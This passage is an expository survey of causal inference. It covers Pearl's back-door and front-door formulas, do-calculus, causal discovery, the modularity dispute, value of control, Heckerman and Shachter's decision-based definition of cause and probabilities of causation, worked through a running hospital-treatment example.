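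To choose what to adjust for in a larger graph, an analyst can use Pearl's *back-door criterion*, which requires a set of variables that includes no descendant of the treatment and blocks every path that starts with an arrow into the treatment. In the first hospital, the condition meets this criterion, but the test result does not because it leaves the path from treatment through condition to recovery open. An analyst who adjusted only for the test result would get recovery rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.68 without. These rates are closer to the truth than those in the raw records, but treatment would still appear to be worth less than its cost of 12 points.

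People seem to grasp the distinction without training. Danks reviews experiments in which participants who learned that one thing causes another concluded that acting on the effect would not change the cause. He also describes a proposed shortcut, in which a person uses causal knowledge to identify the possible causes of a goal and then chooses the one with the best record. The shortcut did nearly as well as full causal reasoning in a large simulation. It works worst when the possible causes are strongly associated with each other. The patient's condition and treatment are strongly associated, and someone using the shortcut would withhold the drug.

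### When the common cause is missing from the records

If the first hospital had not recorded the condition, the adjustment formula could not be used, and the records would not determine the effect of treatment. Of the treated half, 66% recovered, but the records do not show how the untreated half would respond to the drug. Treating everyone could give a recovery rate anywhere from 33%, if none of the untreated half would recover with the drug, to 83%, if all of them would.

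Some effects are computable even with a common cause missing. Pearl's example is smoking, with a hidden gene that may both make people want to smoke and give them lung cancer. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only through smoking. The effect of smoking on tar is then the same as the observed association, because nothing else connects them. The effect of tar on cancer is computable by adjusting for smoking, which blocks the path through the gene. Combining the two gives the *front-door formula*, where s is smoking, m is tar and y is cancer:

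$$P(y\mid do(s))=\sum_m P(m\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(y\mid s',m)\,P(s')$$

Suppose half of people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar. Among smokers, 20% of those with tar and 15% of those without get cancer. Among non-smokers, the figures are 10% and 5%. Overall, 19.5% of smokers and 5.5% of non-smokers get cancer. Adjusted for smoking, the risk is 15% with tar and 10% without, so the risk would be 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 10% = 14.5% if everyone smoked and 10.5% if nobody did. Smoking therefore causes 4 points of the 14-point gap between smokers and non-smokers, and the gene accounts for the other 10.

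Pearl's *do-calculus* consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, so researchers do not have to look for a new formula for every graph. In each rule, Y is the outcome, X is a set of variables already fixed by intervention, W is a set of other observed variables, and Z is the set that the rule changes.

| Rule | What it permits | Y and Z must be d-separated by X and W in the graph without |
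|---|---|---|
| 1 | dropping the observation z | arrows into X |
| 2 | replacing do(z) by the observation z | arrows into X, and arrows out of Z |
| 3 | dropping do(z) | arrows into X, and arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W once the arrows into X are gone |

In the first hospital, removing the arrows out of treatment leaves only the path through the condition, and conditioning on c blocks that path. Rule 2 therefore turns P(r | do(t), c) into P(r | t, c). Removing the arrows into treatment leaves only the path from treatment to condition through recovery, which is blocked because recovery is a collider, so rule 3 turns P(c | do(t)) into P(c). Multiplying the two and summing over c gives the adjustment formula. In the second hospital, rule 3 does not apply because an arrow runs from treatment to condition.

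Pearl proved the rules correct and conjectured that no others were necessary. Two teams, Ilya Shpitser with Pearl and Yimin Huang with Marco Valtorta, confirmed this in 2006. Huang and Valtorta's proof is in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012). Dawid (2014) explains in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that if a causal expression can be reduced to purely observational terms, the do-calculus can find the reduction. When the do-calculus cannot find one, none exists, so the hospital that did not record the condition cannot get a formula from the graph, and the analyst needs an experiment, another variable or a further assumption.

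All of this starts from a graph that someone has already drawn. Pearl says his method is meant to test whether the assumptions in a diagram are sufficient for computing an effect, not whether they are true.

### Learning the arrows from data

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines wanted to infer at least some of the arrows from the data. They needed two assumptions to link causes to independences.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The condition has the same form as the expert's judgements in a Bayesian network, except that the parents are now causes. It is plausible only if the model includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. Under the *faithfulness condition*, there are no independences beyond those the causal Markov condition implies. Kłopotek (2020), in *p-d-Separation*, quotes an early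 version by Spirtes and colleagues that combines the two conditions, in which a graph represents a distribution when variables are d-separated in the graph if and only if they are independent in the distribution.

Under these assumptions, the theorem on Markov equivalence becomes a procedure for discovery. Verma and Pearl give one in three steps.

1. Draw a plain line between two variables unless some set of other variables makes them independent.
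2. Wherever a and b have no line between them but share a neighbour c, check whether they are independent given c together with the set that separated them. If they are not, c is a collider, so draw arrowheads into c from both sides.
3. Add any arrowhead without which the graph would have a cycle or a new unshielded collider.

Kłopotek counts more than 5 × 10²⁶ possible graphs for twelve variables. Four variables have 543, and for the patient records the procedure cuts these down to eight. It finds that the test has no direct link to treatment or recovery. It cannot determine the direction of the other four links, because each points one way in some of the eight graphs and the other way in the rest. Common sense leaves only the two hospitals' graphs, since recovery comes last and a test result does not cause illness.

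Data on another variable could distinguish them. Suppose a rota assigns patients at random to one of two doctors, and one of them gives the drug more readily. In the first hospital both doctors see equally ill patients, and doctor and condition are dependent only among patients with the same treatment. Treatment is therefore an unshielded collider, and step 2 directs the arrow from condition to treatment. In the second hospital the readier doctor's patients have more severe conditions because more of them have had the drug, and the dependence disappears once treatment is known. The method works here because the random assignment affects which treatment patients get, much as it does in a randomised trial.

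Verma and Pearl also extend the method to hidden variables, using a double-headed arrow for a dependence that comes from a hidden common cause. Allowing for hidden variables means the output supports weaker causal conclusions, because many lines that might have stood for a cause may also stand for a hidden common cause.

In *From Association to Causation via Regression*, the statistician David Freedman (1997) judged that nearly a century of attempts to deduce causes from patterns of association had failed in the social sciences, and that the mathematics of path models and automated searches tended "to obscure rather than clarify the assumptions". The theorems don't contradict this, because the eight graphs for the patient follow from the data only if both conditions hold. Critics have found problems with both.

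### The dispute over modularity

*Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (1999) contains the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's best-known counterexample to the causal Markov condition, a factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage. On any day when the process runs, it produces the chemical with probability 0.8, by pure chance. It also gives off a pollutant on exactly the days when it produces the chemical. The process is the only cause of both, so the Markov condition implies that they are independent on days when it runs and occur together on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of those days, but they occur together on 80%.

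Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended the condition in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition*, also from 1999, by tying it to intervention. They assume *modularity*, meaning that one can in principle intervene on any variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others. They argue, roughly, that when a variable's direct causes are held fixed, any variation it still has comes from outside the model, as though someone were intervening on it at random. If a second variable changes along with this leftover variation, then intervening on the first would change the second, which is what it means for the first to cause the second. So a dependence that remains when the direct causes are fixed is a sign that the graph lacks an arrow.

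The argument is persuasive when each variable has its own independent source of chance. But in Cartwright's factory, a single chance event produces both the chemical and the pollutant, so the leftover variation in one does not resemble an intervention on it alone. Hausman and Woodward hold that two mechanisms are distinct only if someone could in principle interfere with one without changing the other. If nobody could stop the pollutant without stopping the chemical, the factory has one mechanism with two products, and a graph with two separate arrows misdescribes it.

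Cartwright replies that many ordinary causal systems are not modular. In a car's carburettor, the shape of one chamber governs several relationships between air and fuel, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relationship also alters the others. She sees modularity as a convenient property of some systems, whereas Hausman and Woodward see it as close to part of what we mean by separate causal relationships. Examples are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because each side can redescribe them.

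A doctor can use the truncated factorisation for treatment without settling this. It requires only that one mechanism, the previous doctors' way of choosing whom to treat, can change without altering the tables for condition and recovery. That may not hold in the hospital. If treating everyone left the nurses too busy to look after anyone properly, recovery would fall below 0.75 even though the graph described the past correctly. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask what would justify regarding an action as an intervention of this kind, and look for the answer in symmetries between the situations in the data and the one the decision-maker faces.

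Faithfulness fails when effects cancel exactly. Cartwright uses an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects balanced, women who took the pill would get thrombosis as often as women who did not, and a search that relied on that independence would miss a real cause.

The patient records come close to such a case. If the first hospital's doctors had treated five in seven of the severe cases and two in seven of the mild ones, about 69% of both treated and untreated patients would have recovered, because the benefit of treatment would have cancelled the worse prospects of those who received it. The discovery procedure would then find treatment and recovery independent overall but dependent given the patient's condition. It would draw arrows from both into the condition,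 wrongly making recovery a cause of the condition, and nothing in its output would indicate the error.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the numbers in the tables came from any smooth distribution, an argument Verma and Pearl take from Spirtes and colleagues. Cartwright answers that people often design devices and policies to make harmful effects cancel. A hundred patients are also too few to distinguish exact from approximate cancellation. In the records, recovery differs by 6 points between the two groups, but in a sample of that size chance alone would typically move the difference by about 9.

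Woodward's account of causation does not depend on faithfulness because it defines causes by interventions. If we could hold pregnancy fixed and change who takes the pill, the rate of thrombosis would change. The pill is therefore a cause of thrombosis by a route that does not go through pregnancy, even if its total effect is zero. This account explains what the arrow means, but it does not help someone infer the arrow from observational records alone.

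### The value of control

Decision analysts long avoided the word "cause", but they had a practical use for interventions. The *value of control* is the most a decision-maker should pay an imaginary wizard to set a variable, rather than just reveal it.

For a doctor in the first hospital with no test, the best expected utility is 63. Learning each patient's condition adds only 1. Making every patient's condition mild raises the utility to 80, because nobody needs the treatment and 80% recover without it, so control of the condition is worth 17. Control is worth more because it removes most of the illness, while information only improves the choice of treatment, which was already nearly as good without it.

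An analyst may draw the arrow between a condition and its test result in either direction without changing the test's value as information, but the direction matters a great deal to someone who would forge the result.

| What happens to the test | Expected utility if C causes X | Expected utility if X causes C |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 63 | 63 |
| Doctor sees an honest result | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Someone sets every result to negative, and the doctor knows | 63 | 75.6 |

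In the true graph, no directed path leads from the test to recovery, so forging a negative result does not help the patient. Under the reversed graph, the same forgery would wrongly appear to reduce the share of severe conditions from 50% to 11%. A doctor unaware of the forgery would believe every patient to be a good risk and treat no one, for an expected utility of 60, which is lower than that of a doctor with no test.

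Shachter and Heckerman give a commercial version, in which a company sees a forecast of demand before deciding how much stock to hold. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" would earn the company nothing. It should want to control how the forecast depends on demand, since a perfect forecast would be worth as much as knowing demand. They therefore distinguish setting a variable from controlling how it responds to its causes. For the patient, a perfect test would raise expected utility from 63.4 to 64.

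They also distinguish both from the value of the good news that a variable has taken its best value. For example, choosing to pay no income tax would be very pleasant, but learning that one will pay none is usually a sign of having lost one's job. The three values are equal when the variable has no causes in the model, or when its causes matter to the decision-maker only through the variable.

A wizard sets one variable without directly affecting anything else, which real interventions seldom do. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, describe interventions by their *purity* and *quality*, and use purity to correct earlier calculations of the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman explain purity with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for money and gets it through the death of his son.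 The wish made him richer, but his son's death also affected his happiness. Similarly, a software upgrade meant to fix bugs may introduce new ones. If a drug made every patient's condition mild but also lowered everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, the expected utility would be 60 instead of 80, and the doctor would do better without it.

Matheson and Matheson measure quality, or how reliably an intervention achieves its purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that a slightly imperfect intervention may be worth little even when a perfect one would be very valuable, so a high value of control does not by itself justify a project. A pure drug that turned only half of the severe cases mild would leave a quarter of patients severely ill. Treating everyone would still be best, by half a point, with an expected utility of 70.5. Half the cure is worth 7.5, less than half of the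 full cure's 17, because the doctor still cannot tell who needs the treatment and accepts its drawbacks in every case.

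## Cause defined by what a decision can change, 1990 to 1995

Any definition of cause that starts from interventions has the difficulty that people already need some causal knowledge to judge whether an action sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. For example, readers of "The Monkey's Paw" can tell that the wish did more than make the father rich because they already know that losing a son makes people unhappy.

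Heckerman and Shachter illustrate the problem with an investigator who wants to know whether feeling wealthy makes people happy. She gives someone a large sum of money and tells him that it is stolen. If he doesn't care where money comes from, the gift is an intervention on wealth alone. If he does care, as is more typical, the gift also affects his happiness directly. The investigator can't tell whether the gift is an intervention on wealth alone until she knows whether it directly causes happiness, but the concept of intervention was supposed to define causation.

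Pearl takes *atomic* interventions of this kind, which set a single variable, as basic. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines take cause itself as basic. Heckerman and Shachter wanted to start from ideas that do not mention causes, so they chose Savage's acts, consequences and states. They first published the theory in a 1994 conference paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), and revised it twice in 1995.

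### Responding to a decision

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if it would take the same value whatever the decision-maker chose, in every Savage state she thinks possible. A patient's condition on admission is unresponsive to the later choice of treatment. Recovery is responsive if, in at least one of those states, the patient would recover under one treatment but not under the other.

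The theory also needs a conditional version. Write Xₐ(s) for the value that X takes in state s after act a. X is unresponsive to the decision *in states limited by* Y if, for every possible state s and every pair of acts a and b,

$$X_a(s)=X_b(s)\quad\text{whenever}\quad Y_a(s)=Y_b(s)$$

In words, whenever the choice would make no difference to Y, it would make no difference to X either.

In Heckerman and Shachter's main example, a doctor recommends for or against a drug. The patient then takes it or not, and is cured or not. These two acts and four consequences give 4² = 16 Savage states, of which twelve are plausible.

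| Patient | Takes the drug if advised to | Takes it if advised not to | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | yes | no | helped by the drug, hurt by it, cured either way, cured neither way |
| Defier | no | yes | the same four |
| Always-taker | yes | yes | cured, not cured |
| Never-taker | no | no | cured, not cured |

In the other four states, the recommendation changes whether the patient is cured without changing whether he takes the drug. Someone who believes that a recommendation alone cannot cure this disease rules out those four states. For that person, cure is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the drug.

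A set of variables C is a set of *causes* of x, with respect to some decisions, if x is unresponsive to those decisions in states limited by C and no smaller part of C meets this condition. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of cure with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation is also a cause of cure, since the same advice to the same patient always has the same result. A variable can have several sets of causes, at different points along one chain.

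Under this definition, a variable that the decision cannot change has no causes with respect to that decision and cannot be a cause of anything else. For example, the severity of a patient's condition is not a cause of recovery with respect to the choice of treatment. It could be a cause only with respect to a decision that can change it, such as whether to vaccinate people before they fall ill.

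Heckerman and Shachter count this as an advantage. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), the first of the 1995 papers, points out that Pearl's causal graphs require a causal explanation for every dependence between variables. Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, the doctor can use the association between condition and test without deciding what causes it, as long as nothing she can do would change either.

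The definition relies on a restricted kind of counterfactual judgement, about whether something would be the same whatever the decision-maker did. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can easily make such judgements. The only evidence they offer is that, in their experience, decision-makers are comfortable making them.

### Where probability and responsiveness part

A variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of that decision. The state alone determines the variable's value, and the choice of act provides no information about the state.

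An outcome can respond to a decision even when its probability is the same whatever the decision. Suppose someone bets heads or tails on a fair coin, and the person who tosses it does not know the bet. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so winning responds to the bet. Yet the probability of winning is one half for either bet. Someone who could not see the coin could not detect the dependence from any amount of data on bets and wins.

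The conditional versions differ even more, because limited unresponsiveness does not imply conditional independence. Heckerman and Shachter said in 1994 that it does, but withdrew the claim in 1995. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients are compliers, who follow the doctor's advice and will be cured with or without the drug. The other half are always-takers, who take the drug whatever the doctor advises and will not be cured in any case. If the doctor recommends the drug, everyone takes it and half are cured. If the doctor advises against it, only the always-takers take it and none of them is cured. The advice does not affect whether any patient is cured, but it changes who takes the drug, so cure depends on the advice among those who take it.

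A bet on a coin toss tests the idea that causes run in one direction. If the bettor can't be cheated, "the coin matches the bet" and "the bettor wins" always have the same value, so each is a cause of the other. If there is any chance that the bettor will be cheated, matching is still a cause of winning, but winning is no longer a cause of matching, because a cheated bettor loses whether or not the coin matches.

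The other case is a gas in a cylinder with a movable top. If an engineer puts weights on the top and lets it move, she sets the pressure, and pressure is a cause of volume. If she fixes the top at a chosen height, she sets the volume, and volume is a cause of pressure. She cannot do both at once. Which one causes the other depends on what the engineer can do.

### Two faults of the ordinary diagram

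By this definition, an ordinary influence diagram can be wrong in two ways. It can lack an arrow where there is a cause. In a diagram of the coin bet that leaves out the coin, winning is independent of the bet, so the rules do not require an arrow between them. It can also have an arrow that suggests a causal route where there is none. In the example of the useless drug, an analyst who does not model the types of patient must draw an arrow directly from the recommendation to cure, even though the recommendation has no effect of its own.

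The 1994 paper adds a test to fix the missing arrows. For each variable, the analyst checks whether the decision could still change it if its parents stayed the same. If so, the analyst adds arrows until the decision can no longer change the variable with its parents fixed. This does not remove the misleading arrows.

Neither fault matters for choosing an act, because both diagrams still give the right probabilities for each act. In the coin bet, the bettor loses nothing from the missing arrow, because the two bets are equally good.

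Leaving the coin out of the diagram matters if someone offers to show the bettor the coin before she bets. With a prize of 100, seeing it would raise her expected winnings from 50 to 100, but the diagram without the coin cannot represent that gain.

### Putting the Savage states back

A *mapping variable* describes how one variable would respond to every setting of certain other variables. In the recommendation example, t(r) describes how taking the drug depends on the recommendation, and its four values are complier, defier, always-taker and never-taker. c(t) describes how cure depends on taking the drug, and its values are helped, hurt, cured either way and cured neither way.

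An always-taker who is cured may have been helped by the drug, or may have been cured without it. The list of states does not distinguish these cases, because nothing the doctor recommends would stop him taking the drug. For c(t) to be well defined, some further decision must be able to change whether he takes the drug, and must affect everything else only through whether he takes it.

Heckerman and Shachter define such an intervention, without mentioning causes, as a decision to which the target variable responds and to which every other variable is unresponsive in states limited by the target. An atomic intervention must also offer the options of setting the target to each of its values or leaving it alone. Paying the patient a small sum to take the drug affects cure only through the drug, whereas a large sum might also pay for better health care. Injecting the drug secretly meets the definition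 if the drug works chemically, but not if it is only a placebo, because then the cure depends on the patient knowing about it.

The gift of stolen money fails too, since the recipient's happiness would change even if his sense of being wealthy stayed the same. The definition is not circular, and it adds a precise question to ask, but anyone who can apply it to the gift already knows most of what a causal claim would have told them.

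An influence diagram is in *canonical form* if every variable that responds to a decision is a descendant of a decision, and every descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty then lies in variables that no decision can change. To build one, the analyst

1. lists the unresponsive variables before the responsive ones;
2. finds a set of causes for each responsive variable;
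3. adds a mapping variable that says how it responds to them; and
4. works out how the unresponsive variables, including the new ones, depend on each other.

For the patient with the test, recovery R is the only chance variable that responds to treatment T. The analyst adds a variable R(T), which records whether the patient would recover with treatment and whether they would recover without it. The arrow from the condition to R now points to R(T). The condition has two possible values, the test has two and R(T) has four, which gives the sixteen Savage states that the ordinary diagram left out.

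This diagram needs nine probabilities, compared with seven for the ordinary diagram: one for the condition, two for the test and three for R(T) in each of the two conditions. The recovery rates do not determine the two extra probabilities. The table shows two imaginary drugs that fit the same recovery rates, a harmless one that never prevents a recovery and a double-edged one that often does.

| The patient recovers | Harmless drug, severe | Harmless drug, mild | Double-edged drug, severe | Double-edged drug, mild |
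|---|---|---|---|---|
| only if treated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| only if untreated | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| either way | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| neither way | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With either drug, 60% of severe cases recover if treated and 40% if untreated, and the figures for mild cases are 90% and 80%.

### The match with structural causal models

Alexander Balke and Pearl arrived at the same device in 1994 and called it a "response function". *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) applies it to an example in which Ann and Bob are invited to a party. A variable with four values represents whether Bob will go if and only if Ann does, go if and only if she doesn't, always go, or never go. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes the method as moving all the probability from the causal relations to additional variables. It also notes Pearl's assumption that one of the deterministic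 models built this way is the true one.

Pearl's own framework is the *structural causal model*. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: a set of background variables that the model does not explain, a set of variables that it does, a function for each of the latter, and a probability distribution over the background. Each explained variable gets its value from its direct causes and a disturbance u drawn from the background:

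$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant.

Heckerman and Shachter prove that a structural causal model is a special case of canonical form. Each disturbance is a mapping variable if every chance variable has its own atomic intervention, there are no other decisions, and each variable's causes are its parents and its intervention. This gives definitions for two terms that Pearl leaves undefined. A disturbance is a list of responses, and "exogenous" means unresponsive to every decision. A structural causal model can also represent any diagram in canonical form, although it may need hidden common causes.

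The two notations differ in size. Suppose that a gene affects both whether patients follow advice and how they respond to the drug, and that each variable has two values.

| Model | Gene | Taking the drug | Cure | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence diagram | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Canonical form | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Balke and Pearl's model, gene left out | none | 3 | 12 | 15 |
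| Structural causal model, independent disturbances | 1 | 15 | 15 | 31 |

The structural causal model is the largest because its disturbances also determine how each patient would have behaved with the other version of the gene. There are four combinations of gene and advice, so a patient has 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of taking the drug. Canonical form leaves out what would happen with a different gene, because no decision under consideration could change the gene. It lists four patterns, with probabilities that depend on the gene.

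### What a clairvoyant could tell the doctor

In 1974, SRI's analysts ran into the problem that even a clairvoyant cannot reveal an outcome that still depends on the doctor's choice. Ronald Howard had developed a version of canonical form to solve this problem by 1990. The clairvoyant can reveal R(T), because no decision affects it.

A doctor who knew R(T) would treat only the patients who recover only if treated. Those patients would each have a utility of 88, the 60% who recover without treatment would have 100, and the rest would have zero. If h is the share of patients who recover only if treated, the expected utility is 60 + 88h. This is 73.2 for the harmless drug, where h is 0.15, and 95.2 for the double-edged drug, where h is 0.40.

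A doctor with no information reaches 63. Knowing how each patient would respond adds 10.2 with the harmless drug and 32.2 with the double-edged one, while knowing the condition adds only 1. Most of the benefit of information therefore comes from learning how patients with the same condition differ.

Nobody can observe the mapping variable R(T) in full, but a test may give evidence about it. Heckerman and Shachter imagine one that measures how susceptible a smoker's lung tissue is to cancer. The value of knowing R(T) is the most any such test could be worth. Once a test exists, an ordinary trial can measure recovery with and without treatment for each test result, and the doctor can calculate the test's value from those rates alone. Before then, the mapping variable is useful for deciding whether such a test would be worth developing.

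### Would the patient have recovered anyway?

Canonical form also gives a procedure for answering counterfactual questions. For example, a patient who tested positive, received the treatment and recovered might ask whether the treatment was necessary.

1. Make a second copy of the treatment and of recovery, the two variables that would differ. Keep a single copy of the condition, the test result and R(T), which treatment cannot change.
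2. Give the second recovery variable the same function as the original.
3. Enter "positive", "treated" and "recovered" as evidence, and set the second treatment variable to "untreated".
4. Use any ordinary method of inference to find the probability of recovery in the second copy.

Of all patients, 45% are severe cases with a positive test and 10% are mild cases with a positive test. If the doctor treats everyone who tests positive, those who recover make up 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 36% of all patients. With the harmless drug, those who would have recovered anyway make up 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 26%. The probability that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway is therefore 0.26/0.36, or about 72%. With the double-edged drug, no severe case would recover both with and without treatment, so those who would have recovered anyway make up only 0.10 × 0.7 = 7% of all patients,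 and the probability falls to about 19%.

The shared variables carry information from the patient's recovery into the imagined situation. An ordinary influence diagram would give a new, untreated patient with a positive test a 47% chance of recovery, but it cannot use the fact that this particular patient recovered with treatment.

### What no experiment can settle

The harmless drug and the double-edged drug would give the same results in any trial, since a trial measures only how many patients recover with treatment and how many without. For any drug with these results, the share of patients who recover only if treated must exceed the share who recover only if untreated by 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, so it is at least 0.15. It is at most 0.40, because only 40% of patients do not recover without treatment. The harmless drug is at the low end of this range and the double-edged drug is at the high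 end.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work from 2000, give the general formula. Writing t for treatment, t′ for no treatment and r for recovery, and leaving out any other information,

$$\max\{0,\;P(r\mid do(t))-P(r\mid do(t'))\}\;\le\;P(\text{recovers only if treated})\;\le\;\min\{P(r\mid do(t)),\;1-P(r\mid do(t'))\}$$

They found such limits by treating the possible shares as unknowns and the data as linear constraints, then searching for the largest and smallest answers. The limits are *sharp*, meaning nobody can narrow them without a further assumption or other data. A larger trial only makes the estimates of the two recovery rates more precise.

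One sufficient assumption is that treatment never prevents a recovery. The share is then exactly the difference between the two rates, 0.15. The assumption is partly testable because it implies that the overall recovery rate in the old records lies between the rate if no one is treated and the rate if everyone is. The recorded rate was 0.69, between 0.60 and 0.75, so the records are consistent with the assumption, but they are also consistent with the double-edged drug.

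Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, also derives narrower limits by using other facts about each person. The patient's condition doesn't narrow them here, because calculating the limits separately for severe and mild cases and averaging them gives 0.15 and 0.40 again. Data on a gene might narrow them. Suppose the gene divided the severe cases into equal halves. In one half, 20% recover with treatment and none without. In the other, everyone recovers with treatment and 80% without. Then exactly 20% of each half would recover only if treated. Without data on the gene, that share of severe cases could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

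Tian and Pearl also consider the *probability of necessity*, the chance that someone who had the treatment and recovered would not have recovered without it. For the treated patients in the old records, neither the trial's two recovery rates alone nor the records alone, if they leave out the condition, put any limits on this probability. Together they place it between 27% and 79%. This works because the trial shows how everyone would do without treatment and the records show how the untreated patients did, so the difference comes from the treated patients.

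The same quantity matters in court when someone blames an illness on an exposure. Courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, reasoning that it is then more likely than not to be responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious. If nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. A ratio above 2 therefore guarantees a probability above one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the ratio is below 2. For severe cases, the ratio of recovery rates is 1.5, so the probability that a treated patient's recovery was due to treatment could be anywhere from one third to one.

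### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of gap is normal. They sort questions into three layers: association, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. A structural causal model determines the answers in all three. For a given model, a layer *collapses* into a lower one if every model with the same answers in the lower layer also has the same answers in the higher one.

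The *causal hierarchy theorem* is the result that, for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses into a lower one. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a topological notion of smallness. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models.

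The two hospitals with the same records illustrate the gap between association and intervention. To illustrate the gap between intervention and counterfactuals, Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a trial in which half of the treated patients survive, as do half of the untreated patients. In one model, each patient would have the same outcome with or without the treatment. In another, the treatment reverses every patient's outcome, curing all who would otherwise have died and killing all who would otherwise have lived. If a patient took the treatment and died, the probability that she would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. No experiment on treatment and survival alone can distinguish the two models.

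The patient table shows why such pairs are so common. If one patient who recovers either way and one who recovers neither way are replaced by one who recovers only if treated and one who recovers only if untreated, the counterfactuals change but every recovery rate stays the same. With one treatment and one outcome, this exchange or its reverse is always possible unless one of the two recovery rates is 0 or 1.

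Exceptions are easy to build. A light that is on exactly when its switch is on has no hidden counterfactuals, and engineers design many devices to behave this way. The theorem shows only that data from a lower layer are not enough by themselves, so inference is still possible with added assumptions, such as a causal graph or the premise that a drug never harms.

### The price of relativity

Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, whether one thing causes another depends on the decisions under consideration. Their example is whether a person's sex causes breast cancer. Someone might believe that changing the chromosomes at conception would change the risk but that an operation at birth would not. For that person, sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second. They argue that the unqualified claim has no definite meaning, so the definition improves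 on ordinary talk.

The problem could also lie in the variable "sex", which here covers both chromosomes and anatomy. A model with a separate variable for each could represent chromosomes, but not anatomy, as a cause of the cancer without referring to a decision. The gas is a better example for Heckerman and Shachter because pressure and volume are already precise.

The definition is harder to apply to variables that nobody can change. The moon causes tides whether or not anyone can move it. Heckerman and Shachter allow imaginary decisions for such cases, so an astronomer may consider a decision to move the moon. But there are many ways to imagine moving it, and she has to choose one that affects the tides only through the moon's position. She can state this requirement in terms of unresponsiveness, but she needs her theory of gravity to check it.

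Causes also become partly subjective. In the 1994 paper, one person thinks that smoking causes lung cancer, and another thinks that a gene causes both the cancer and the pleasure of smoking. Heckerman and Shachter call both "correct" as long as each acts consistently with their beliefs. This view suits an adviser helping a client choose, but it is less suitable for a scientist who wants to know which of the two is mistaken. Heckerman and Shachter also say that recognising causes has no benefit for people who cannot intervene, but such people may still want to explain what happened or decide who was responsible.

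Models in Pearl's tradition are also partly relative to the agent. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents divide explained variables from unobserved background differently because they can observe different things. A physician with a patient's DNA results can include a variable that another physician has to leave in the background. But the mechanisms are the same for both physicians, regardless of what either can observe or do.

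### Which event was the cause?

Knowing every counterfactual would not settle what caused a particular outcome. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug in the morning and the patient recovers. If the nurse had forgotten, a colleague would have given the same drug in the evening, and the patient would have recovered after that dose instead. Most people would still say that the morning dose caused the recovery.

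In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2013) say that a precise and useful definition of *actual cause* is "notoriously difficult" to give. Under their own definition, which uses structural equations, an event is roughly a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had certain other facts been held fixed. If we hold fixed that the colleague gave no drug in the evening, recovery does depend on the morning dose, so the dose counts as a cause. Halpern was still revising the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

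Whether the dose is a cause also depends on which variables the model contains. If the model includes only the morning dose and recovery, the dose is not a cause, because the patient recovers whatever the nurse does and there is nothing else to hold fixed. Halpern and Pearl accept that, under their definition, one event causes another only relative to a particular model, and that the answer may differ between two closely related models.

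## Causal inference without counterfactuals: the dispute since 2000

Judging whether a drug cured a past patient requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without it. A doctor with a new patient has the easier question of how likely recovery is with the drug and without it. Since his 2000 paper "Causal inference without counterfactuals", Dawid has argued that most of causal inference is about questions like this doctor's, which can be answered without counterfactuals. In a 2020 lecture, *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, he suggested renaming the field "assisted decision making". He set out its foundations in a paper on statistical causality, posted in 2020 and published in 2021. A year later he remarked that two decades of advocacy had had disappointingly little effect.

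### One distribution for each act

To choose without Savage states, Dawid needs only one probability distribution of the outcome for each act. His example is someone with a headache who is wondering whether to take two aspirins. In general, the expected utility of an act a is

$$EU(a)=\sum_r P_a(r)\,u(r,a)$$

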